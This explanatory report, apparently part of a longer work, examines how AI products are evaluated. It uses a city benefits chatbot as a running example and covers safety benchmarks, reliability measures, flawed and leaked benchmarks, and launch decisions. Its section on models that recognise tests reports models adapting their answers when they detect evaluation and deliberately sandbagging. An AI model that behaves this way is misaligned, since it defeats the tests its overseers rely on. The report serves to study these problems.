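The safety test would also miss several other problems. It uses single messages, so it can't show whether the chatbot forgets the size of a household halfway through a conversation. Version 1.0 leaves out bias. MLCommons lists the test in English, French and Chinese, so it wouldn't cover messages that residents write in Vietnamese.

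The grade would still help the city choose a model. Some residents who have lost their jobs will mention suicide, and a model that does badly in that category is a poor choice even if it answers questions about benefits well.

### Harm depends on the setting and the user

Benchmark developers often leave out whatever depends on context. Artificial Analysis covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or child abuse. It omits bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on the situation. It plans to add such areas later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives fairness as an example of this dependence on context, since a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one.

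People also disagree about what is harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One had worked on mental health and found that clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm, so the project needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of grading. Another thought a benchmark should record such disagreement, because stereotypes that are offensive in one country may mean little in another. Recording disagreement seems more honest, but conflicting views are hard to turn into one pass mark.

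Limited language coverage is another obstacle. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

Even when everyone agrees that a reply is harmful, the amount of harm depends on how often people request it. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by the share of real requests that fall into the category the benchmark tests. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

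| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column follows the formula. The paper's own figures for violence and sexual content don't match it and reverse the order of those two categories.

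The model failed seven times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but its estimated number of failures on sexual content is about 800 times as high. A team would also need to weigh severity, because one reply that encourages suicide could do more damage than thousands of sexual replies. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity. The estimates are rough, because benchmark prompts may be harder than real requests. They also apply to a general chatbot, and a food-stamp website would get a very different mix of questions.

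### Attacks change and questions leak

Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 benchmarks use a fixed set of test data, but attackers can change their methods. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval let a program revise its attacks based on the target model's responses. The program's success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Methods that worked on one model often failed on another, so a set of attacks that is hard for one system may be easy for the next.

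MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system did worse on it than on the ordinary test, and that some dropped by a full grade or more. But the draft also uses single messages and fixed attacks, and MLCommons warns that its judging models make too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

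Ordinary harms change too. One of the five people Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned a recent wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test of health advice would miss. Someone has to keep adding such cases, but only one interviewee regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of them had meant to, but lost the incentive because nobody could tell whether anyone was using the benchmark. Five people can't represent the whole field, though their reasons would apply to many academic projects, which rarely have money for upkeep.

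Publishing the questions can also make a benchmark less reliable, because a model trained on them may handle them well without being any safer on similar ones. The interviewee who regularly updated a benchmark said a prompt is valid only until someone shares it, and gave each published dataset an estimated expiry date.

MLCommons therefore keeps its official prompts secret and has others in reserve. It also won't reveal exactly which models do the judging, because a supplier could use the same models to filter replies and get a perfect score. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but the city can't check whether the official questions resemble anything its residents would write.

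### What the scores measure

A score can also reflect something other than safety. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, cites analyses in which many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A more capable model may do better on questions about common myths, for example, because it knows more facts. A supplier could then present a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

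The correlation alone doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. A benefits chatbot also needs a model that knows a lot and follows instructions. But it is dangerous to treat a high score as evidence of caution when it might only reflect the model's knowledge.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for the traits behind the scores of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut the amount of testing needed by 97% to 99%.

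That helps anyone with a small budget, but it also suggests that running several similar benchmarks adds little information. An average over all three traits could also mislead the city, because its residents need truthful answers, and a model that refuses too readily might turn away people with ordinary questions about their benefits.

Many scores also no longer distinguish the leading models. On HELM Safety, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, according to Stanford HAI. A product team choosing between two of them would learn very little from comparing their scores.

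These weaknesses are common in AI benchmarks generally. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks and reported that only about half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a summary of the review in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

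A safety score is useful only if the model behaves the same way after release. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated, a finding quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Newer models also increasingly adapt their answers when they detect a safety test, according to a summary of OpenAI's findings in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

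Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of the prompts it doesn't recognise as tests and never on those it does. If it recognises 80% of the test prompts, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 1% (0.20 × 5%). Adding more prompts of the same kind will reduce the margin of error around that 1% but won't move the estimate closer to 5%.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently, and evaluators can look for signs that it has done so. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They call these cases "naive", so a model that hid its sandbagging more carefully might escape notice.

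This may be less of a problem for the city than for the developers of general benchmarks, because a question about savings copied from a real conversation, with the personal details changed, looks like any other question about savings. A request for bomb-making instructions from someone who claims to be a safety researcher is easier to recognize as a test.

### What developers disclose

A shared benchmark helps buyers only if suppliers publish their results on it. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024.

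Stanford HAI's report shows that the problem persisted. It checked which results the developers of seven leading models had reported on nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities, such as fairness and factual accuracy. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only five of the 63 possible results for safety and related qualities. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

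Stanford HAI points out that developers run their own safety tests. Those tests may be more demanding than the public ones, but buyers can't use them to compare suppliers if each company chooses different tests. The models in the comparison date from 2025, and reporting may have improved since then.

Even less information is available about agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used agents and asked the developers for corrections.

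| What the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries across eight safety and testing topics. The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, where 66% of entries had no information, compared with 44% for chat products. Many business suppliers publish security certificates instead, but these don't show how an agent behaves when a customer gives it confusing instructions.

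Only four developers sent substantive comments, so some entries may be blank even though the developer ran tests privately. But Dai and colleagues inspected open-source agent projects directly and also found few adversarial tests.

The interviews by Li and colleagues suggest why suppliers may not bother with public benchmarks. Interviewees from industry said they tested products with red teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks, even though they had built some themselves. Their private tests changed constantly as new problems appeared. These methods are sensible, but nobody outside the company can check the results.

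### One standard or many?

Supporters of a common standard want to make suppliers comparable and accountable. Kaiyom and colleagues call public reporting of standardised safety tests "vital for understanding the risks of language models". One of Li and colleagues' interviewees said an outside benchmark could hold developers to account independently of their own work on the model. A supplier that chooses its own tests can leave out the ones on which it does badly, and a small city can't run the missing tests itself. Most leading developers already publish results on the same few capability benchmarks, which shows that common reporting is possible.

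Critics reply that safety depends on more than the model. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a user who wants to sell shoes or one who wants to steal passwords. Yu and colleagues argue that strong scores can create a false sense of security. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because their developers haven't shown that the benchmarks measure what they're meant to.

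That last judgement seems too harsh. A test can be a poor measure of safety in general and still show that a model will help someone build a weapon. Relying only on local tests also has a drawback, because the city would write the questions, grade the answers and decide whether it had passed.

The two sides are partly talking about different harms. A shared benchmark works for harms that are much the same everywhere, such as giving instructions for making a nerve agent. It can't be used to judge whether a reply about food stamps is safe, because that depends on the state's rules and the resident's circumstances. The hardest cases fall between these two. Every city should protect residents' private information, for example, but details that a caseworker may properly see would be a serious leak if they reached a neighbour.

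### A shared method with local content

Cities could agree on how to test without using the same questions. Propel's test set already does this on a small scale with its paired questions about Texas and California. A fuller version might divide the work like this:

| Part of the test | Shared by every city | Decided locally |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The chatbot wrongly discourages an eligible household | Which households are eligible |
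| Questions | Templates, such as an applicant with savings | Amounts, languages and residents' own wording |
| Grading | Two caseworkers grade separately and report how often they disagree | The correct answers |
| Result | The failure rate, its margin of error and the version tested | The pass mark |

MLCommons (2025) has published a prototype for agents, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, which tests a product on one specific task at a time. To reach each level, the product must meet reliability thresholds for additional principles, such as staying within its set limits. The same principles apply to an agent that issues refunds and one that books appointments, but the test cases differ. MLCommons acknowledges that good coverage would take "immense effort" because it would require tests for thousands of tasks.

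Yu and colleagues built a local benchmark to show how their advice would work in practice. It covers conversations with American teenagers about mental health. They used survey data to estimate how common each problem is and a clinical scale to weigh its severity. A language model graded the replies, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items.

Their results also show how easily readers could misinterpret a local score. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models gave substandard replies 12.5% of the time. The estimate also depends on the number of users, and the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had about 20 times Claude's share. A public health official might want the total, but a school choosing a chatbot would need the rate per conversation, so a shared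 method would have to require both figures.

Even if cities followed the same method, their results wouldn't be fully comparable, because some states' rules are harder to explain than others. Cities might also be tempted to write easy questions. An outside body could reduce that temptation by adding its own secret questions and regrading a sample of the replies. That body would need people who know each state's rules, so sharing a method would probably save more on designing the tests than on running them.

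## Why is reliability so rarely measured?

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated period and under stated conditions. Developers care about it. When Pan and colleagues asked people who build agents about their priorities, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% put compliance first and 3% put governance first. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the usual agent benchmark runs each task once and reports the share of successes. That share doesn't show whether an agent that succeeded today would succeed at the same task tomorrow.

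### What an average hides

Suppose the city builds an agent that files households' monthly benefits paperwork, and 90% of its filings are correct. A household that uses it for eight months needs eight correct filings in a row. If each one independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance of that is:

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

More than half of the households would have at least one faulty filing, although the agent's average looks respectable.

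The measure pass^k captures this as the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to Yao and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark τ-bench has agents deal with simulated customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but pass^8 is more useful to a household that needs every filing to be right.

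To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all the possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Five runs contain ten possible pairs. If four of the five runs succeeded, six of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6.

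The figure of 43% assumes that every household's paperwork is equally hard. Failures often cluster on particular inputs instead, such as households with self-employment income, and this changes the result:

| How the failures fall | Average success | All eight filings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every household has a 90% chance each month | 90% | 43% |
| Half the households have a 100% chance and half have 80% | 90% | 58% |
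| Nine in ten households always succeed and one in ten always fails | 90% | 90% |

With an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 can't fall below 43% as long as each household's attempts are independent of one another, and concentrating the failures in certain households can only raise it. But the third row is still bad for the tenth of households who get a faulty filing every month however often they try again. The city would probably find that fault sooner, because a single test with the right kind of household would expose it. Random failures are harder to find and fix, since the same household may be fine on the next run.

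For a chatbot that answers each resident once, average accuracy matters more than pass^k. At 90% accuracy, 10,000 conversations a day contain about 1,000 wrong answers, whichever row applies. Repeated runs would still help the team distinguish wrong answers caused by a gap in the policy manual from those caused by random variation between runs.

### Reliability has grown more slowly than accuracy

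Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model supported it. They also had a model reword each task in five ways, changed the format of the data the agents received, and made tools fail at random.

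Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed:

| Successful runs (of 5) | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, which keeps consistency separate from accuracy but means that nobody should read the score alone.

Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

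One weakness of the overall comparison is that most models already scored near the maximum for coping with failed tools and changed data formats. These two measures make up two-ninths of the overall reliability score and had little room to improve. The low consistency scores don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that reliability lags.

Many models still had trouble with reworded tasks, though the newest ones generally did a little better. The researchers compared only average accuracy on the original and reworded tasks, so gains on some tasks could hide losses on others.

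Agents that fail unpredictably can still be useful if they ask for help when they are likely to fail. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But a chatbot that is 80% confident in every reply and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and a city using it still couldn't tell which replies to send to a caseworker. That requires higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Models have generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest do worse than earlier ones.

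These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and the models tested are older than the best available in late 2026. Readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

A newer result shows why a reliability score should be reported with an average. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* counts a task as solved only if all five runs succeed. On Toloka's own benchmark of business tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of tasks by this standard, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 50.1%. If every task were equally hard, 57.8% would correspond to a success rate of about 90% on each run. If the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its success rate on each run would be 57.8%. The five-run score alone doesn't show whether the model is inconsistent or unable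 to do about two-fifths of the tasks.

The objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway holds when its average success rate is very high. At 99.9%, all eight of a household's filings would be correct at least 99.2% of the time, leaving little to measure separately. But at 90%, the chance that all eight are correct could be anywhere from 43% to 90%, as shown in the table for the city's filing agent.

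### The cost of repeated runs

The researchers' method requires at least ten runs of each task before anyone tests for faulty tools or changed formats. For a simple chatbot, grading the replies costs more than generating them. If the city ran 100 questions eight times each, a caseworker who spent three minutes on each reply would need 40 hours to grade them. The team could reduce this work by repeating only questions that a program or a well-tested LLM judge can grade, such as Propel's pair about savings in Texas and California. But it would then learn little about how consistently the chatbot handles questions that need a caseworker's judgement.

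Teams also have less reason to measure reliability when a person checks each output. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this checking helped coding assistants become popular despite their inconsistency. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Checking only helps if the person notices the failures, however, and most of the Claude Code testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

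### Why most products have no benchmark to rerun

A team willing to pay for repeated runs still needs a set of tasks with known answers. Pan and colleagues' interviews revealed three obstacles.

In regulated fields, the data needed to measure reliability are rarely public. Medical and insurance records are private, so a team can't download thousands of past cases and compare its agent's decisions with the correct ones. Two of the teams spent months collecting and labelling their own data.

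Products also differ from client to client. One team that builds voice agents has to work with each client's private tools and adapt the dialogue to the local area. A benchmark built for one client wouldn't fit the next, and good results for one client would be weak evidence about how the product performs for another.

The third obstacle is delay, which is why the team working on insurance approvals learned of some mistakes so late. If an insurer's decision takes three months to arrive and the team edits its prompt every week, the result applies to a version from about a dozen edits ago. The team also can't rerun the same case with a different document to see what would have happened. It could ask an expert to predict the insurer's decision, but then the test measures agreement with the expert.

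The underlying model may also change during that time. At least one team kept an old model running beside a newer one because its agent depended on the old model's particular behaviour. A reliability figure for the old model wouldn't apply to the new one.

Coding avoids most of these problems. Millions of lines of code are public, along with records of the faults users reported and the changes that fixed them. The code behaves much the same on any suitably configured computer, and a program can run the tests soon after the agent finishes. Researchers can therefore give many agents the same fault to repair, as often as they like, without waiting for a customer or an insurer. But these advantages also have a drawback, as the best-known coding benchmark shows.

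### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. It passes if its own fix satisfies two sets of hidden tests, one checking that the bug is gone and the other that nothing else broke. Because some of the problems were unclear or had unfair tests, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each. The 500 that passed this review became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies soon routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models.

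By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
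|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests require a function with a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check for unrequested work | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard for models. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

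Some models had prior information about the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced parts of some descriptions or solutions. Gemini reproduced details of one fix when given only the problem's ID number.

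This shows that all three models were trained on some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores. If leaked knowledge explained all 31 of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes, it would have added about six percentage points to its score. Leaks could also distort a reliability test, because a model that has memorised a solution may well produce it on every run.

Wrong answer keys are also a problem outside coding. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in them. Accuracy was higher on the remaining tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their results better, since a faulty key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys don't explain why it was low. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* on eight more benchmark reviews.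 Epoch AI had verified one benchmark, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. It also calls for tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, while acknowledging that these take a lot of work.

### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI has tried something similar with tasks from its own research and design work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

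The percentages are shares of the items on a grading rubric, so a score of 82% or 65% doesn't mean that a model could take over that much of the work. Hong and colleagues noted that the leaders in the October round, which tested older models, also scored 65%, but that a manager would have rejected all their outputs or sent them back for changes. The same gap appears on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. As with repeated attempts, the probabilities multiply, so a model that independently meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time will meet all 20 only about 12% of the time.

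Grading such work takes people who know the job. For its October round, Epoch gave each model about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Someone then had to judge whether an experiment would be informative or whether a chart was too cluttered. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still put too much into its graph.

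Reviewers may also have to open the files and check that the work is real. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design project in which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model the picture should have shown was malformed. The center built an automatic judge to reduce the cost of grading but concluded that it still needed human judges. Epoch's November test is another reason for caution about automatic grading, because the models preferred their own output to better human work.

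Epoch's approach makes leaks less likely and allows more than one good answer, but it doesn't measure consistency. In October, each of the six models attempted each of 11 tasks once, which already left 66 pieces of work to grade. Five attempts per model at each task would have produced 330.

Hong and colleagues had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try "most of the time", and Epoch now partly automates that step. Eight charts in a row would all be acceptable about two-thirds of the time if "most of the time" means 95%, but less than 2% of the time if it means 60%.

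## Why do products launch with poor test results or none?

A team can have a good test set, get a bad result and launch anyway. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. One interviewee's team measured groundedness, or how well the retrieved documents support a chatbot's answers. When the interviewee asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody replied when the interviewee asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores.

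### Finding the cause of a bad score

Suppose the city's benefits chatbot also scores 0.5, because the retrieved passages support only half of its replies. The fault could lie in the search step, the prompt or the model. To find out, the team takes 100 saved questions for which a caseworker has marked the correct passage and answer. It changes one part, reruns the questions, and restores the original before changing the next part. The results might look like this:

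| Version tested | Grounded replies (of 100) | Correct replies (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 50 | 55 |
| Original chatbot, run again | 52 | 54 |
| Correct passages supplied by hand | 85 | 83 |
| Prompt tells the model to use only the passages | 78 | 48 |
| Newer model | 54 | 60 |

Running the original again changes the counts by a point or two, so the team should ignore differences that small. The newer model's five extra correct replies could also be chance. Supplying the correct passages helps far more than anything else, which suggests the search step is the main problem.

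The stricter prompt makes the chatbot less accurate, though a team that tracked only groundedness would consider it a success. The model now repeats whatever the search finds, including passages from the wrong page of the manual. With the original prompt, it sometimes ignored a bad passage and answered correctly from what it had learned in training.

Changing one part at a time can miss faults that appear only when several parts interact. One interviewee said a failure could come from a combination of six things, and that finding the cause then took a separate set of tests. If the chatbot had six parts with two versions of each, testing them one at a time would take seven runs, including the original, while testing every combination would take 64. At three minutes a reply, caseworkers would need 35 hours to grade the seven runs and 320 hours to grade all 64.

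Van der Maden and colleagues recommend recording each change, its date, its effect and whether the team kept it. Without a way to isolate problems, one interviewee's team often threw everything out and started again. Another team listed the outcomes it wanted to avoid, turned them into requirements and linked each test to a requirement. A failed test shows which requirement the product did not meet, though the team may still have to work out which part of the product caused the failure.

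The researchers attribute the gap largely to the technology, since so many parts of an LLM product affect one another. That explains why a team might not know how to raise a score of 0.5, but not why nobody would say whether 0.5 was bad enough to withdraw the product. A team can set that threshold before testing, for example by agreeing to postpone the launch if fewer than 80 of the 100 replies are correct.

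### Why bad results don't stop a launch

Agreeing on such a rule is hard when people want different things from the product. Ten of the 19 interviewees had trouble agreeing on what the testing was for. One said their employer cared most about made-up answers, while the vendor, the users and the engineers might each care about something else. The team that measured groundedness chose it partly because it was the option people "were rejecting the least". Colleagues who accept a measure that reluctantly will probably find it easy to dismiss a bad score.

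Ten interviewees also said they had to win support for testing. One worked on an early-stage project that was competing for money inside the company, and user tests mattered only as far as they helped it get more funding. A test that might reveal a serious problem is a risk to such a project.

Results can also arrive too late. One interviewee said that when testers report a problem near the end of development and have no solution, the response is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The product then keeps known faults that nobody will pay to fix. By then the city might have announced a launch date and reassigned some of its call-centre staff, so even a short delay would be awkward. Another interviewee advised building the testing tools before the product's features, so that the team benefits from them throughout.

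These accounts come mostly from people who wanted more testing, and none of the 19 had a background in product management. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) reports the managers' side, based on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in similar jobs. The managers saw themselves as applying standards set by senior leaders, although engineers and ethics specialists often see them as the people who decide whether a product launches. The managers could organise a team review or set rules on private data by themselves, but they needed the company's backing for audits, red teaming or a delayed launch.

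Smith and colleagues report that some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where there was leadership commitment and company principles. This is a correlation, and companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways, such as having more money. Some participants used generative AI at work but did not build products with it. Still, the result fits the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, which describe testers who could find a problem but had no power to delay the launch.

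Lack of awareness is a less convincing explanation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry, covering safety, fairness, privacy and related subjects. It found that awareness had grown and that companies had made responsible AI work more routine, but that staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations.

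### What testing costs

Expert time is often the largest expense. *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, required about 1,400 hours of expert work at $24 an hour, or roughly $34,000. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports paying 38 experts a total of $48,700 to write and check questions, and spreading each person's work over 30 to 60 days to prevent mistakes from tiredness. Each question in *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, took experts an average of three hours.

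The price depends heavily on whose time the team needs. The simpler tasks in *ORCA* took about 35 minutes each, including checking. At that speed and rate of pay, a product team could build a test set of 200 cases for about $2,800. But *Metric Match* (2026) notes that cancer specialists can charge up to $500 an hour. At $500 an hour, 200 cases that took three hours each would cost $300,000.

The city is much closer to the lower figure. At 35 minutes a case, 200 cases would take one caseworker about three weeks of full-time work. It would probably take longer, since caseworkers have other duties. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months on their data.

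Running the tests can also be expensive, especially for agents, which may call a model dozens of times to finish one task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running three leading models on five benchmarks at June 2026 prices. One pass through a benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270, and a pass through SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935. A team that ran SWE-bench Verified 30 times while adjusting its agent would spend about $21,000 to $28,000.

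Repeating tests to measure reliability multiplies their cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, and running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests agents that operate computers, and its developers ran each model only once. They were following the practice of an earlier benchmark, on which a single run could cost thousands of dollars, and they expected the average over more than 300 tasks to vary little. But results on individual tasks can still vary between runs when the average is steady.

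Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of testing agents by stopping a run once the agent's behaviour makes the outcome predictable, such as when it keeps trying the same failed fix. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the number of steps by 26% and changed each agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points. But the method learns from other agents' past attempts at the same tasks, and while thousands of these exist for public benchmarks, there are none for a team's new test set.

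These costs don't justify leaving a simple chatbot untested. The $40,000 project covered 21,730 attempts at tasks, at about $1.84 each. Even at that price, the city could run 200 questions for less than $400, and a chatbot that answers one question at a time should cost far less to run than an agent. The ten hours of grading by hand are a bigger obstacle.

### Who pays for a delay, and who pays for a fault?

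The cost of a delay is obvious, while the benefit of more testing is uncertain and may go to someone else. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost a city $50,000, mostly to keep extra staff in its call centre. The tests would have a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would otherwise keep 1,000 eligible households from applying for three months. If the fault went uncaught, each household would miss out on $300 a month, for a total of $900,000, and the city would spend another $100,000 dealing with the problem.

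| | Cost if the fault occurs | Expected cost (one-in-ten chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| City | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

The extra testing is worth $100,000 on average, twice what it costs. But the city would save only $10,000 of that, because the federal government funds food stamps and the lost benefits wouldn't come out of the city's budget. The city therefore has a financial incentive to launch now. A company has a similar incentive if its users bear most of the harm, though it may also lose customers or face a lawsuit.

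This calculation leaves out residents whom a working chatbot would have helped during those four weeks. If the chatbot would have led enough other households to apply, delaying it could do more harm than launching it with the fault. The city should weigh the harm to residents from launching against the harm from waiting, rather than assume that waiting is always safer.

### Who is responsible, and where the money goes

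A bad test result is easier to ignore when nobody has the job of acting on it. In the survey by HFS Research and QualiZeal, 29% of respondents said several teams shared ownership of AI quality with no single owner, and 8% said nobody was clearly accountable. HFS adds these together to report that 37% of companies run AI in production with no named function accountable for its quality, but that figure includes respondents whose organisations had no AI in production.

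Shared ownership can also work when everyone knows their duties. Caseworkers might grade the city's replies, for example, while programmers maintain the tests. But each group may assume another will stop a bad launch. HFS asked who owned quality, so the answers don't show how many companies had someone with the power to stop a launch.

HFS also criticises most of the companies that did name an owner. It says the 22% that gave the job to their data science or machine learning team have a conflict of interest, because that team built the model. It approves only of the 15% that gave it to a quality engineering team, and QualiZeal sells quality engineering. The conflict of interest is real, but the people who built the product also know best how to fix it, so they can run the tests as long as someone else can delay the launch.

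Naming an owner doesn't help much if that person lacks time and money. Among the same respondents, 65% said their quality engineers had taken on testing AI models in roughly the past two years. Only 24% said budgets and staff had fully kept pace with the team's wider duties, while 29% said the team had received no extra resources or had shrunk. HFS Research's *AI Transformation* (2026) describes a separate survey of 500 companies, in which only 14% had both a coherent AI strategy and a matching change in who was accountable. The other 86% could include companies with clear accountability but no coherent strategy.

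Budgets for reliability do seem to be growing. In VentureBeat's August survey, Plumb reports, respondents chose the one area of reliability or evaluation in which they expected investment to grow most over the next year:

| Area | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| People reviewing outputs | 31% | 30% |
| Monitoring products in use | 30% | 26% |
| Automated evaluation | 19% | 21% |
| Safety and policy evaluation | 16% | 11% |

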